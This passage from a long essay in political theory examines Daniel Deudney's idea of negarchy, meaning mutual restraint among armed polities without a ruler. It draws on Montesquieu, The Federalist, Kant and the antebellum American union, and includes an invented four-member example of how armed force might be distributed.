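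Deudney has become gloomier about this gap. *Turbo Change* (Deudney 2018) argues that science and invention now change human affairs faster than people can forecast the results or adjust their institutions. He rejects the comforting picture of Earth as a spaceship, which suggests that someone is steering, and compares humanity's situation to a mat of debris on a narrowing river from which there is no return. The 2024 chapter adds that new weapons constantly threaten to make hard-won arms control agreements obsolete. These passages make the charge of determinism hard to sustain, but they also give readers less reason to expect the needed union to form.

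### Where is the threshold?

Deudney never says what level of violence interdependence counts as intense. Without an independent measure, the thesis could become circular, with "intense" meaning whatever level makes anarchy intolerable.

The measure of whether anarchy is tolerable has to be how much harm actors could do, and how quickly, rather than how many people have died. In 416 BC the Athenians, using only oared ships and hand weapons, captured the island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Anarchy with such weapons is supposedly tolerable, but for the Melians it was as final as any nuclear war. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, have never fired a nuclear weapon at one another. People have misjudged such potential harm badly before. In 1937 British planners feared that German bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war. The Blitz of 1940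 and 1941 killed a little over 40,000 in eight months.

Deudney's focus on capability also leaves out intentions. Wendt once remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. On a strict reading of Deudney's definition, Britain and France are in a first anarchy, since each could devastate the other and no government has authority over both, yet neither population worries much about it. Deudney could answer that friendships change faster than arsenals, and that security which depends on goodwill is fragile. That is reasonable over a century or more, but over a decade a government would be foolish to treat Britain and North Korea as the same kind of danger.

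Republican security theory identifies the right things to estimate, which are a weapon's reach, speed and destructiveness, but it gives no figure at which anarchy stops being tolerable. This matters least at the extremes. Two countries that can destroy each other in half an hour are clearly past any sensible limit, and the Aztecs had nothing to fear from China. Even for nuclear weapons, though, Deudney admits that nobody has good grounds for saying how likely their use is or what would follow. The missing figure matters more for weapons in the middle of the scale and for ones that nobody has used yet.

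## Mutual restraint without a ruler

Deudney wants to replace a first anarchy with *negarchy*, an order in which actors impose common restraints on violence on one another, without a superior power. In his Theory Talks interview, he defines it by the "simultaneous negation" of hierarchy and anarchy. The term covers relations within a country, such as those between a legislature and an executive, and relations between polities. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney describes "balances all the way up and down".

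In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney called negarchy an "intermediary structure", which suggests a halfway point on a line from anarchy to hierarchy. By the time of the Theory Talks interview, he preferred a triangle with negarchy as its third corner. On a line, less anarchy always means more hierarchy, and an order in the middle has some of the dangers of both. On a triangle, a society can move away from both dangers at once, as Deudney believes republics do.

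*Negative federalism* is negarchy among polities. It means a union with no central sovereign that works mainly by dividing or removing its members' powers to do harm. The phrase does not seem to be Deudney's own. In the interview he speaks of a "compound republican union", and in the 2024 chapter he writes "Republican-Federal" and says the union should be "confederal, not federal", meaning that members could leave.

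The word "negative" has a precedent in the work of John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator who died in 1850. *The Philadelphian system* quotes him in its notes. Calhoun contrasted the positive power of acting with the negative "power of preventing or arresting action", and thought that the negative power makes a constitution. He wanted vetoes largely to protect slavery, which shows that a veto can also protect its holder's power to oppress people at home.

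Many federalists hope for much more from a union than Deudney does. Studebaker, in *Why Federalism*, argues for a supranational federal republic that would prevent war, sustain commerce, and open up new forms of social and cultural life. Deudney's union would deal only with the most powerful weapons and the technologies behind them. This narrow scope makes it easier for countries with different economies and religions to join, but gives their citizens fewer reasons to feel attached to the union.

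### The devices

The simplest method is to divide control of weapons. Each member keeps some force of its own, so no member has enough to coerce all the others. Members can also divide a single weapon by storing its parts in different places under different guards. Using it then requires other people's help, and the time it takes to assemble the parts gives others a chance to object.

A union can also require several authorities to agree before anyone uses force, an arrangement that Deudney calls "concurrent authorities". Thomas Cromwell applied the same principle in 1538, when he ordered English parishes to keep their registers in a chest with two locks and to give one key to the priest and the other to the churchwardens. Suppose three officials must approve an attack, and each would approve an unjustified one one time in ten. If they judge independently, all three will approve it only one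 time in a thousand. But if each would approve a justified attack nine times in ten, all three will agree to it only 73 percent of the time. Three officials who rely on the same faulty radar, or who owe their jobs to the same party leader, are not much safer than one, because their judgments are not independent.

Shared command works badly once fighting has started. Deudney recounts in *The Philadelphian system* that the American framers considered a dual executive like Rome's two consuls but rejected it because of Cannae, where Hannibal destroyed a Roman army in 216 BC while the consuls were taking turns commanding. A union can avoid this problem by requiring several people to agree before it uses force, then letting one person direct that force.

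Members can also bind one another through shared institutions, which Deudney and Ikenberry have called "co-binding". In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Deudney also proposes binding members through courts open to everyone, with power to try individual leaders for breaking the union's rules. Arresting one minister is much easier than punishing a whole country, provided that someone in that country is willing to make the arrest.

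Under what Deudney calls "correlative constitutionalism", all members write matching restrictions into their own constitutions, so a government that breaks them has to defy its own judges, legislators and officers. Members thus restrain one another without a general enforcer above them. There is a peaceful precedent in the European Union, where 25 governments signed a treaty in 2012 that required a balanced-budget rule in national law, preferably in the constitution. France and Italy have nevertheless continued to run large deficits. Matching rules do little if a country's own institutions will not apply them.

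Finally, the members keep the common body nearly unarmed. Deudney would ideally allow it only "the most residual capacities for violence". It could employ inspectors, judges and guards but not conquer a member. He compares the design to an egg carton. Realists often picture states as billiard balls that knock together, but he thinks nuclear weapons have turned them into eggs, which need something to keep them apart and would gain nothing from a bigger ball.

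A union of the whole planet would have no foreign enemy, and defence against foreigners is the usual reason for giving a central government an army. Reilly credits this point to H. G. Wells but replies that nature can be an enemy too. He cites the theory that the earliest river-valley states became despotic by managing water, and suspects that some people worried about climate change have similar plans for the whole planet. A government that controlled everyone's water or energy could coerce people without many soldiers, so a central government without an army is safe only if its other powers are also limited.

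The right to leave is a further check on the centre, because members who can leave freely don't have to fight to do so. But a member that wants to rearm can also use this right. Deudney's design therefore depends heavily on delay. If rearming takes months and inspectors notice it early, the other members have time to respond to a withdrawal.

### Two conditions

Deudney's argument implies that an order of this kind must meet at least two conditions, though he does not quantify them. No member can be strong enough to overpower the rest, and the common body cannot be strong enough to overpower the members.

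In this invented example, four members (North, South, East and West) share a union with a small centre, and the larger force always wins. The figures are percentages of the union's total armed force.

| North | South | East | West | Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 6 | Both conditions hold |
| 55 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 3 | Slides into anarchy |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 58 | Slides into hierarchy |

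When North has 28 percent, the other three members have 66 percent combined, and any two of them are enough to stop it. The centre has 6 percent, less than West, the weakest member, so any member could resist an order from the centre alone. North and the centre together would have 34 percent, still less than the other three combined.

When North has 55 percent, everyone else combined has 45, so nobody can make North comply if it ignores a ruling. The other members then have little reason to trust the rules, so they rearm and look for outside allies, and the union becomes a set of promises among states in anarchy. North might later conquer them, replacing the anarchy with an empire.

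With 58 percent, the centre can defeat all four members at once. The members may keep their votes and courts for years, but only while the people who run the centre choose to respect them.

The two conditions do not protect a minority from a majority alliance, even in the safe distribution. Among four members, some pair is always at least as strong as the other pair. In the first row, North and South together have 52 percent, enough to overpower East, West and the centre combined. Vetoes may help, and James Madison thought that having more members would make such alliances harder to form.

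Shares of force also stop mattering when a weak actor can destroy a strong one. Four members with 25 percent of the force each and a centre with none would meet both conditions, but they would still be in a first anarchy if each could destroy the others within an hour. Because spreading such weapons evenly makes nobody safe, they have to be dismantled or made slow to use.

Real unions can also survive a dominant member for a long time. The province of Holland paid about 58 percent of the Dutch Republic's common budget for much of its history, and the republic lasted from the late sixteenth century until 1795. Holland's leaders generally preferred leading a union to conquering their neighbours. The conditions describe what members could do to each other, and a union that does not meet them depends on its strongest member's restraint.

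### What it is not

A *balance of power* also prevents any one state from overpowering the rest, but without common rules. States may arm as they like, and they often preserve the balance by going to war. Reilly argues that, on Deudney's own account, the early American union differed only in degree from Europe after the Congress of Vienna, the 1815 settlement after Napoleon's defeat. That difference was large. Europe's great powers consulted one another, but each kept its own army and could make any alliance it wanted. The American states could not make treaties and needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime.

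Under mutual deterrence, each side holds back because the other could retaliate, so both need weapons they can use immediately. Members of a negarchy instead give up the ability to attack quickly.

An alliance under a *hegemon*, a state much stronger than its partners, can keep peace among them, but the partners cannot restrain the hegemon. Athens led the Delian League, which Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC. Within a few decades, Athens had moved the league's treasury to its own city and used force against members that tried to leave.

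An ordinary federal state divides legal authority but gives the centre most of the armed force. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers. The centre of a negative federation could not intervene in this way, so people oppressed by their own member government would lose a possible rescuer. Deudney has to count that as a drawback of his design.

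Decentralisation alone guarantees neither mutual restraint nor the absence of a ruler. The British Parliament set up a separate parliament for Northern Ireland in 1921 and suspended it in 1972, which it could do because it had only delegated its power. In a country full of warlords, no central government can take back their power, but nobody restrains them either.

### Is it a third kind of order?

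Waltz recognised only two ordering principles for political systems, anarchy and hierarchy. A defender of his view can ask Deudney who prevails when a member of a union refuses to obey a common rule. If the member prevails, the union is an anarchy with treaties, and if the common body prevails, it is a hierarchy, however weak. Hobbes's argument that whoever can limit a sovereign becomes the real sovereign leads to the same conclusion, that there is no third ordering principle.

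Deudney's best answer is that the members can enforce the rules on each other. In the invented example, South, East and West can stop North, while North, East and West can stop South. Any member that breaks the rules faces a stronger coalition, but a different one forms each time and dissolves afterwards. Hobbes was right that a limit needs greater power behind it, but wrong to assume that the same party must always hold that power.

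The American political scientist Barry Weingast developed a version of this reply in 1997 for the relation between a ruler and his subjects. In his model, a ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one. If he robs one group and only that group resists, he keeps power and the resisters suffer for nothing. If both resist, he loses power. Each group will therefore resist only if it expects the other to join in, and they may disagree about what counts as an abuse. A constitution helps by publicly setting limits on the ruler. Once each group expects the other to resist when he violates those limits, he has a reason to respect them even though nobody has authority over him.

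The model shows that restraint without a superior is possible, but it also has a second stable outcome, in which the ruler buys off one group and exploits the other. Something similar happened among states after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Members of the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, because Britain and France did not want to drive Italy towards Germany. Italy finished its conquest the next year. The members had enough power to stop Italy but could not agree to make the sacrifices required. An enforcement system that sometimes fails is much harder to accept for weapons with which a single successful violation could be decisive.

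Another objection is that negarchy is not really a separate ordering principle. Donnelly (2023), in *Anarchy*, argues that the absence of a government is one way in which a system is *not* ordered, so it cannot be an ordering principle or have fixed effects. In *Ordering Principles* (2023), he calls hierarchy a residual category that lumps together very different systems simply because they aren't anarchic. This helps Deudney against Waltz, because it undermines the two-way choice between anarchy and hierarchy. But it also threatens Deudney's triangle of anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy. He defines negarchy as the negation of the other two, so if they are poorly defined, negarchy is too. He can meet the objection only by relying on the idea's positive content, the particular devices members use to restrain each other.

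Inoguchi's review of *Bounding Power* describes republicanism as a combination of different degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life. This description makes republicanism closer to a mixture of the two than to a third kind of order. For example, a federation might be hierarchical in how it collects taxes and anarchic in how its members choose allies, but neither arrangement would be a new kind of order.

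Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that states with friendly ideas about each other can live safely without any government. If so, negarchy could be no more than a friendly anarchy. In a note to *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney calls Wendt's phrase too permissive. The American founders knew what anarchy does to states and feared it, so they designed structures to avoid it instead of relying on goodwill.

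Scholars have not settled on a replacement for Waltz's scheme. *After Anarchy?* (2025), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes continuing efforts to find a new conceptual foundation for the field. Hierarchy and heterarchy are among the concepts being considered. A heterarchy has several rankings, so an actor at the top of one may be lower in another. Many unions would fit this description, but it leaves out the restraint on violence that Deudney cares about most, because actors can be ranked in several ways and still be free to kill each other.

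Part of the dispute is about definitions. If "hierarchy" covers every system with a government, it puts Switzerland and North Korea in the same category, which is unhelpful to anyone interested in safety. If "anarchy" covers every system without a supreme enforcer, many constitutional democracies are anarchies at the top, since nobody stands above the president, the legislature and the highest court. Deudney's third term is useful because it marks a difference that both definitions obscure.

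A union of this kind can last for centuries, but it hasn't always kept its members at peace, and some such unions have become ordinary federal states. The Swiss cantons kept a loose union from the late Middle Ages until 1847, apart from some years under French control. They also fought several civil wars, and after the last one they adopted a federal constitution with a stronger central government.

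### Does it need good citizens?

Deudney holds that procedures, more than virtue, keep a modern republic intact. Reilly calls this "almost certainly a grave error". He says Deudney has accepted without question Kant's claim that even a nation of devils could maintain a republic if they were intelligent enough, since each devil's selfishness would check the others'. Reilly argues that courts, elections and inspections depend on some honesty and public spirit in the people who run them, and adds that the world is "full of failed states with splendid constitutions".

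The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest, but in the next two years Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people. Kant's devils can also get around the checks by bribing each other, since giving three officials separate keys does not stop someone who can afford to bribe all three.

Better evidence comes from places that received the same institutions at the same time. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), political scientist Robert Putnam studied the regional governments that Italy had set up in 1970 with nearly identical powers. Some worked well and others were slow and corrupt. Their performance was more closely related to how many people joined clubs, read newspapers and voted in referendums than to wealth. Critics replied that centuries of bad government in the south could explain both the weak civic life and the weak regional governments.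 On either view, the formal rules alone do not explain the results.

"Neglect" is too strong for Deudney's work as a whole. His notes to *The Philadelphian system* cite studies of republican symbols and of compromise as a norm that held the American union together. He told Theory Talks ideas and identities are a vital part of his research, and that most problems of American democracy are rooted in the "limits and corruptions of the people". In the 2024 chapter, Deudney wants members of the union to teach parallel lessons about nuclear weapons, and their leaders to swear oaths and gather for ceremonies. He even suggests that the leaders might sit as close to an occasional nuclear explosion as is minimally safe. These proposals concede much of Reilly's point. They might strengthen an existing habit of restraint, but Deudney gives little reason to think oaths would restrain a ruler who had already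 captured the courts.

Mutual restraint may require a culture narrower than general virtue. In Weingast's model, people can be selfish as long as they recognise abuses and expect others to resist them. But this expectation has to exist across the whole union. A French officer who refuses an illegal order needs some confidence that a Russian or Chinese officer would do the same. Reilly calls popular sovereignty the key to all negarchy and finds it almost wholly absent above the national level. Treaties can create inspectors and courts within a few years, but trust between the peoples of rival states usually takes much longer to build.

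## Montesquieu and the Federalist on the security of republics

The French magistrate Montesquieu gave the classic statement of the problem of republican security in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). He argued that a small republic falls to foreign armies and a large one decays from within. He thought good laws could not cure this, because the cause was size itself. In a large republic, he wrote, some citizens grow very rich and start to think they can become great by oppressing the rest. In a small one, people can see what the public interest is and notice when someone abuses it.

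Montesquieu's solution was the *confederate republic*, in which several small states agree to become members of a larger one. Together they can defend themselves as well as a big monarchy, while each stays small enough to govern itself. Someone who wanted to seize power over the whole would find it hard to win equal trust in every member state. If he became too strong in one, the others would be alarmed, and if he conquered a few, the rest could still fight him with forces he did not control. If one member state had a revolt, the others could put it down. If the union broke up, the members would remain sovereign.

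Montesquieu's examples of confederations included the Greek leagues, the Dutch, the Swiss and the German Empire. He ranked the German Empire below the Dutch and the Swiss because it mixed princes with free cities, and he thought monarchs want to expand while republics want peace. He praised the Dutch rule that no province could make an alliance without the others' consent. His model was Lycia, a league of 23 towns in what is now south-western Turkey. Large towns had three votes in its common council, medium-sized towns had two and small towns had one.

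These examples are weaker than Montesquieu's argument. Rome conquered the Greek leagues. The geographer Strabo, Montesquieu's source for Lycia, reported that the Lycians no longer decided on war and peace because Rome decided for them. Montesquieu wrote that Europeans thought of the Dutch union as a "perpetual" republic, but a Prussian army overran it in about a month in autumn 1787. Wolfe (1977), in *The Confederate Republic in Montesquieu*, doubted that the idea could work in practice.

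Montesquieu also anticipated Deudney's thesis about distance and technology. He held that a state should be small enough for its troops to reach any frontier in time. He thought France and Spain were about the right size, whereas Persia needed months to assemble an army. But he based the proper size on the "degree of velocity that nature has given to man", as if that speed would never change. He also rejected the conquest of Europe by a single ruler. If Louis XIV had achieved it, he wrote, nothing would have been more fatal to Europe, or to Louis himself.

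### War, armies and kings

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the 85 essays of *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788, under the shared name "Publius", to persuade New York to ratify the proposed Constitution. The thirteen states already had a common Congress, but it could not tax anyone or enforce its decisions. In a note to *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney reads the first fourteen essays as a cumulative argument about security between groups.

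Hamilton, writing as Publius, began with the danger of war among the states. In *The Federalist 6*, he mocked those who expected separate American republics to live in peace because they were republics and lived by trade. Athens and Carthage were trading republics that often went to war, and the British public had several times pushed reluctant kings into fighting. He thought commerce only changed what people fought about. In number 7, he listed quarrels the states already had. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had killed one another over the Wyoming Valley, New York taxed goods on their way to its neighbours, and the states had not settled who would pay the debts of the Revolution.

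Publius, in *The Federalist 8*, described what repeated wars between the states would do to their governments. At first the wars would be raids, since the states had few forts or professional soldiers, and populous states would easily overrun smaller ones. The weaker states would therefore be the first to build standing armies and strengthen their executives, and larger states would copy them to keep up. People who lived in constant danger would come to see soldiers as their protectors and then as their superiors, and would accept the "risk of being less free". Britain had escaped this because the sea let it manage with a small army. The Atlantic would protect a united America in the same way, but a divided America would look like continental Europe. Hintze drew the same contrast between England and the continent more than a century later.

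This is the closest the old texts come to Deudney's claim that anarchy between states produces despotism inside them. Central America later provided a rough test. Its federation broke up between 1838 and 1841, and its former members then fought several wars, mostly under military strongmen. But they had also fought civil wars and had strongmen while the federation lasted.

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, had two replies. A Philadelphia writer who signed as "Centinel" called the danger of rival confederacies a "hobgoblin" from the "deranged brain of Publius" (University of Louisville, *On International Trade and Commerce*). He also held that occasional wars between states would be better than permanent despotism (University of Louisville, *On Union, Disunion, and the Extended Republic*). In Deudney's terms, Centinel was betting that the states would be in a second anarchy,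 which people can live with. That bet was defensible in an age of muskets and bad roads. But Hamilton argued that the wars would themselves bring despotism, and if he was right, accepting them would not have prevented it.

### Two readings of Montesquieu

The Anti-Federalists also drew on Montesquieu. An essayist writing as "Brutus", whose identity is still uncertain, asked in the *New York Journal* on 18 October 1787 whether the thirteen states should become "one great republic". The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Brutus and Publius on the Nature of the Union* (2025) sets his essay beside Publius's answer. Brutus relied on Montesquieu's warning about large republics. He granted that the Constitution did not abolish the states, but thought it would end in a single consolidated government because Congress could tax without limit and make any law "necessary and proper"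 to its tasks, and federal law would override state law. He expected the states to be left with little money and even less to do. He also argued that citizens of so large a country would neither know nor trust their rulers, so the government would need an army to make them obey.

Five weeks later, Hamilton answered as Publius in *The Federalist 9*. He pointed out that the republics Montesquieu had in mind were far smaller than Virginia or Massachusetts. Anyone who took Montesquieu's warning about size literally would have to accept a king or break the states into dozens of quarrelsome little republics. Hamilton then quoted at length from Montesquieu's account of the confederate republic and argued that the Constitution would create one.

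Brutus was writing about a single large republic and Hamilton about a union of smaller ones, so they disagreed mainly about which of the two the Constitution would produce. Hamilton read Montesquieu too loosely when he claimed that a union remained a confederacy even if the member governments were in "perfect subordination to the general authority". He had some support from Lycia, whose common council appointed the towns' own magistrates. But Montesquieu's protection against a usurper required members with independent forces, which perfectly subordinate members would not have. Hamilton's definition is therefore too loose for Deudney's theory, which depends on that protection.

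Brutus also had more reason for suspicion than he knew, because the Constitutional Convention had met in secret. There, in June 1787, Hamilton had proposed an executive who could serve for life and state governors appointed by the central government. Madison had wanted Congress to have a veto over any state law. The Convention adopted none of these proposals, and in number 39 Madison described the result as partly national and partly federal. This was more accurate than Hamilton's claim, but it did not settle whether the national or the federal part would grow.

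### Size as a safeguard

Madison went further than Hamilton and treated size as an advantage. In *The Federalist 10*, he wanted to "break and control the violence of faction". He defined a faction as a group, even a majority, that acts on a shared passion or interest against other people's rights. In a small republic, a few interests may dominate, and the members of a majority can easily find one another and combine. A larger republic has more religions, trades and regions, so a majority is less likely to share an oppressive aim, and if one does, its members will have trouble acting together.

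Readers have long disagreed about whose safety Madison had in mind. Deudney complains that three influential American scholars, Charles Beard, Robert Dahl and William Riker, took the essay as a defence of economic interests and missed its concern with security between groups. They had some grounds for their reading, since Madison names the unequal distribution of property as the most common and durable source of factions (*Federalist No. 10*, Kolbe Foundation text). Creditors who feared cancelled debts were certainly part of his audience. But he also discussed religious zeal and rival leaders, and armed debtors had recently closed courts in Massachusetts, so property was closely tied to violence in 1787.

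Federalist No. 14 dealt with the practical objection that the country was too big for a republic. Madison argued that a republic can extend as far as its representatives can travel to meet when they need to. He put the average length of the United States from north to south at about 870 miles and its width at no more than 750, making the country not much larger than Germany. He also expected better roads and canals to shorten the journeys. Unlike Montesquieu, he thought the speed of travel could change, and with it the possible size of a republic.

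### Laws that reach people

The next essays explained why the existing confederation was failing. In *The Federalist 15*, Hamilton traced the trouble to Congress's practice of making laws for state governments instead of for individuals. Congress asked the states for money and soldiers, and they sent what they liked. Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. A court can fine or jail a person who breaks the law, but punishing a whole state takes an army. A league that commands only governments must therefore tolerate disobedience or go to war against its own members.

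In Federalist 16, Hamilton argued that enforcing federal measures against a large state would probably end in civil war, because the state could fight back and look for foreign allies. If federal officers dealt directly with citizens, a state could no longer block a measure just by doing nothing. It would have to obstruct the officers openly, and its own judges and citizens might refuse to help.

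Numbers 18 to 20 supported this with the history of Greek, German, Polish, Swiss and Dutch institutions. The heading of number 17 in the Online Library of Liberty's edition gives the general lesson, that federal governments tend more towards "Anarchy Among the Members" than "Tyranny In the Head". The Dutch case does not quite fit. The provinces formally had to agree unanimously on important matters, but in practice the union relied on the stadtholder, a hereditary prince who commanded about 40,000 soldiers and appointed their officers, according to the Kolbe Foundation's text of number 20. Madison concluded that if a union has too few powers, either it will dissolve or someone will seize the powers it lacks.

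Many Americans believed that a weak confederacy protected them from standing armies. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Standing Armies* (2018) recounts how Hamilton attacked this belief, partly because he wanted a national government that stood above the states. His argument is a problem for Deudney, whose planetary union would be a confederation that members could leave. Deudney's proposed courts for individual leaders adopt part of Hamilton's remedy, but they would have no force like the militia, which Hamilton's government could call out when its officers met resistance.

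### Madison's arithmetic

A government that can reach every citizen may also oppress them. Montesquieu's general answer was that "power should be a check to power". In Federalist No. 51, Madison applied this principle by giving each branch of government the means and motive to resist the others, and by having the state and federal governments watch each other. He also wrote that where a stronger faction can oppress a weaker one, anarchy reigns as truly as in a state of nature. Deudney's claim that anarchy and hierarchy are fundamentally alike is very similar.

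In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison tried to show with numbers that a militia could resist a side that had all the soldiers. He assumed that no country can keep more than one in a hundred of its people, or one in 25 of those able to bear arms, in a standing army. For the United States, he thought, this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, 17 to 20 for every soldier, with officers from their own communities and state governments to direct them. The first row below shows Madison's case, and each of the others changes one assumption.

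| Case | Federal army | Militia against it | Militiamen per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen states resist | 25,000 to 30,000 | 500,000 | 17 to 20 |
| Half the militia turns out | 30,000 | 250,000 | 8 |
| Three average states resist alone | 30,000 | 115,000 | 4 |
| One average state resists alone | 30,000 | 38,000 | 1.3 |
| All resist a far larger army | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

The last row is realistic, because Madison's limit of one soldier per hundred people was too low even for his own time. In 1786 Prussia had around 190,000 soldiers and fewer than six million people, or more than three soldiers per hundred people. At that rate, a country of three million could have raised an army of about 100,000.

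The calculation shows that a small army would be heavily outnumbered if the states acted together, but not that it would lose. Madison pointed to the American victory over Britain, but the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* holds that militias were no match for British professionals and could not have won independence alone. Hamilton had written in Federalist 8 that small states with disciplined armies had often beaten larger ones, but he also argued there that citizens could overpower an army as small as Britain's. Madison's reasoning is therefore most convincing where the country is safe enough from invasion to keep few soldiers.

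The state governments matter more to Madison's case than the ratio does. Half a million scattered men with muskets could not easily agree on when to fight or whom to follow, but the states could choose officers, spread news and decide together that the federal government had gone too far. The states' role also resolves an apparent conflict with number 10, where Madison counted on a large country to keep people from combining. Thirteen state governments would give the resistance the nationwide organisation that ordinary factions lacked.

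Madison also assumes that militiamen and soldiers carry much the same weapons, which was roughly true in 1788 but is plainly false of aircraft and missiles. And he seems to have left enslaved people out of his count. An army of 25,000 to 30,000, at one soldier per hundred people, implies a population of 2.5 to 3 million, but the 1790 census found 3.9 million people, of whom almost 700,000 were enslaved. The militia was one of the forces that kept them in slavery, which shows that spreading weapons among many people can make those without weapons less safe, even as it protects those who have them.

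Madison thought Americans would never allow a large permanent army to develop. According to a modern commentary, also titled *Federalist No. 46*, he was right for about a century and a half.

### Publius and Kant

Scholars who study why democracies rarely fight each other usually start from Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In *Publius before Kant* (2004), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Deudney argued that they should look first to the American founders. Reilly found the same argument in *Bounding Power* and called it the book's most shocking claim. Deudney's reasoning is that democracies must survive before they can be at peace with one another, and most early republics were too small to last. Union allowed the United States to become a great power without becoming a monarchy, and the country later helped other democracies survive the world wars and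 the Cold War.

Kant proposed that every state should have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He expected citizens to hesitate before voting for wars that they would have to fight and pay for. These republics would then join a federation of free states. He admitted that a world republic was the rational goal, but states did not want one, so he settled for a league as a "negative" substitute. He also feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally fall back into anarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He preferred a world of separate states, even with the risk of war, to one power that had absorbed the others.

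Kant and Publius agree about the danger of despotism but little else. Hamilton had dismissed the "paradox of perpetual peace" among republics eight years before Kant's essay. His evidence from the ancient republics does not quite answer Kant's claim, because they had no representative government and Kant did not count them as republics. The first war between England and the Dutch Republic (1652–1654) is a harder case for Kant, since both were trading republics with representative assemblies, though neither had a wide electorate. Hamilton's objection to leagues is more damaging. Kant replied in effect that states already have lawful constitutions, so nobody has the right to force them under another. That may be a good reason not to coerce them, but it does not explain why the league would hold together.

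Deudney's own dates weaken the other half of his claim. He ends the American states-union in 1861, so the country that fought in 1917 and 1941 was an ordinary federal state. He could plausibly answer that this country would not have existed without the early union. But that would show that the union made American power possible, not that mutual restraint among its members defended democracy in Europe. The union also grew partly by conquest. In a note to *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney says that many Native American peoples governed themselves democratically, and that the many American attacks on them count against the idea that democracies keep peace with each other.

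### What were the founders building?

Historical work on the founding both supports and complicates Deudney's argument. David Hendrickson's *Peace Pact* (2003) presents the Constitution as an agreement among states and regions that feared war with one another. Hendrickson argues that the founders wanted to avoid both a continent of rival armed states and a single consolidated empire, which are nearly the same two dangers Deudney describes.

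Max Edling's *A Revolution in Favor of Government* (2003) argues that the Constitution's supporters wanted a state that could tax, borrow and raise armies as European states did, but lightly enough that Americans would tolerate it. *The Federalist* contains good evidence for this. Hamilton wrote in number 23 that the powers needed for common defence "ought to exist without limitation". The Constitution let Congress raise an army of any size in peacetime, provided it renewed the funding at least every two years.

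These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people who feared war among the states could want a strong centre to prevent it. Still, Edling's evidence poses a problem for Deudney. If the Constitution allowed a powerful federal army, the early union lacked one partly because of choice, low taxes and the protection of an ocean, not just because of its design. As Brutus had warned, the Constitution allowed a much stronger state from the beginning.

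Law & Liberty's *Refreshing and Disturbing* reviews a book in which Anthony Peacock, like Deudney, reads *The Federalist* as a work primarily about security, but concludes that a republic has to generate enough power to defend itself before it worries about controlling that power. Peacock stresses the energy and warlike character of commercial republics, while Deudney stresses restraint.

The two dangers Deudney describes are already in the old texts, so on this point he is not reading a modern theory into them. Hamilton wrote in number 9 that the small republics of Greece and Italy had swung between "the extremes of tyranny and anarchy", and the political theorist Gottfried Dietze had already read *The Federalist* as a treatise on peace and security in 1960. It is more doubtful that the authors shared one theory. Deudney says in a note that he treats Publius as a single voice and as the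 authoritative guide to the Constitution. But Hamilton and Madison were writing newspaper essays to win a vote, they had wanted different constitutions from the one they defended, and within a few years they led opposing parties. Inoguchi's review of *Bounding Power* praises Deudney for treating the classical theorists "as if" they had taken part in one debate. That is a fair way to build a theory but a risky way to find out what each of them meant.

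Deudney departs furthest from his sources when he extends their argument to the whole planet. Montesquieu and Publius both wanted union largely for protection against outsiders. In Montesquieu's account, terror of Roman arms drove the peoples beyond the Rhine and the Danube to join together. A union of all humanity would have no outsiders to fear, so its members would have to fear one another's weapons enough to join and to stay.

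## The American union of states, 1787 to 1861, and its collapse

The United States before its Civil War is Deudney's main historical evidence that armed polities can restrain one another without a ruler. He called this order the *Philadelphian system*, after the city where delegates wrote the Constitution in 1787. The name contrasts it with the *Westphalian system* of independent sovereign states, which textbooks trace to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The federal government lacked a state's monopoly of force, but Deudney adds in *The Philadelphian system* that the members had too little autonomy to count as separate states. Reilly calls the union an "anti-state".

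Deudney borrows a distinction from German legal writing between a *Staatenbund*, or union of states, and a *Bundesstaat*, or federal state. He thinks the United States changed from the first to the second in the Civil War. As partial support, he quotes the historian James McPherson, who observed that "United States" was generally a plural noun before 1861 and a singular one after 1865.

Deudney also cites the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the country in 1831 and saw "twenty-four small sovereign nations" bound into a union. But a chapter published by the Hoover Institution quotes Tocqueville as concluding that Americans had "not a federal government but an incomplete national government". He reached that conclusion because federal law applied directly to individuals, though he saw the states as small nations because they did most of the governing.

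### How the union worked

The first element of the Philadelphian system was popular sovereignty, under which the people only lent authority to the federal government and the states. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, quoted by Deudney, considered this "consistent abolition of sovereignty within the body politic" perhaps the greatest American innovation in politics. Deudney admits that in practice people still said the states kept sovereignty in certain matters. Americans of the time disagreed about who held sovereignty, and so do the several scholars of the system whom Craninckx (2023) compares in *A More Perfect Union*, though they all treat it as central.

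It was clearer who controlled the weapons. A 1792 law enrolled free, able-bodied white men aged 18 to 45 in militias, and the states organised these militias and appointed their officers. The federal army had about 700 men in 1789 and about 16,000 in 1860, when there was one soldier for every 1,900 people. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007) traces this mix of militias and regulars to the Revolution, when militias supplied large numbers of half-trained men and a small regular army supplied skill and endurance.

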